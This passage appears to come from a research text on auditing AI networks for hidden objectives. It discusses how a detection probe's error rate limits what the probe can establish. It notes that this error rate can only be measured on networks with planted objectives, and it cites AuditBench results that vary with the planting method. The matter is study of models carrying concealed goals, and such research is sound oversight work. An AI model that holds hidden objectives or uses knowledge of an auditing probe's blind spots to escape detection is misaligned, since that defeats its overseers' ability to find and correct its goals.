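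With $r = 0.9$, a probe with $f = 0.5$ would still establish that α is at least 0.8. If $f$ is 0.9 or more, the probe establishes nothing about α. To measure $f$, researchers need networks whose $Y^*$ they already know, and at present the only such networks are those in which they planted it. Success rates in *AuditBench* varied by more than a factor of two with the planting method, so an error rate measured on planted objectives may not apply to objectives that arise during ordinary training.
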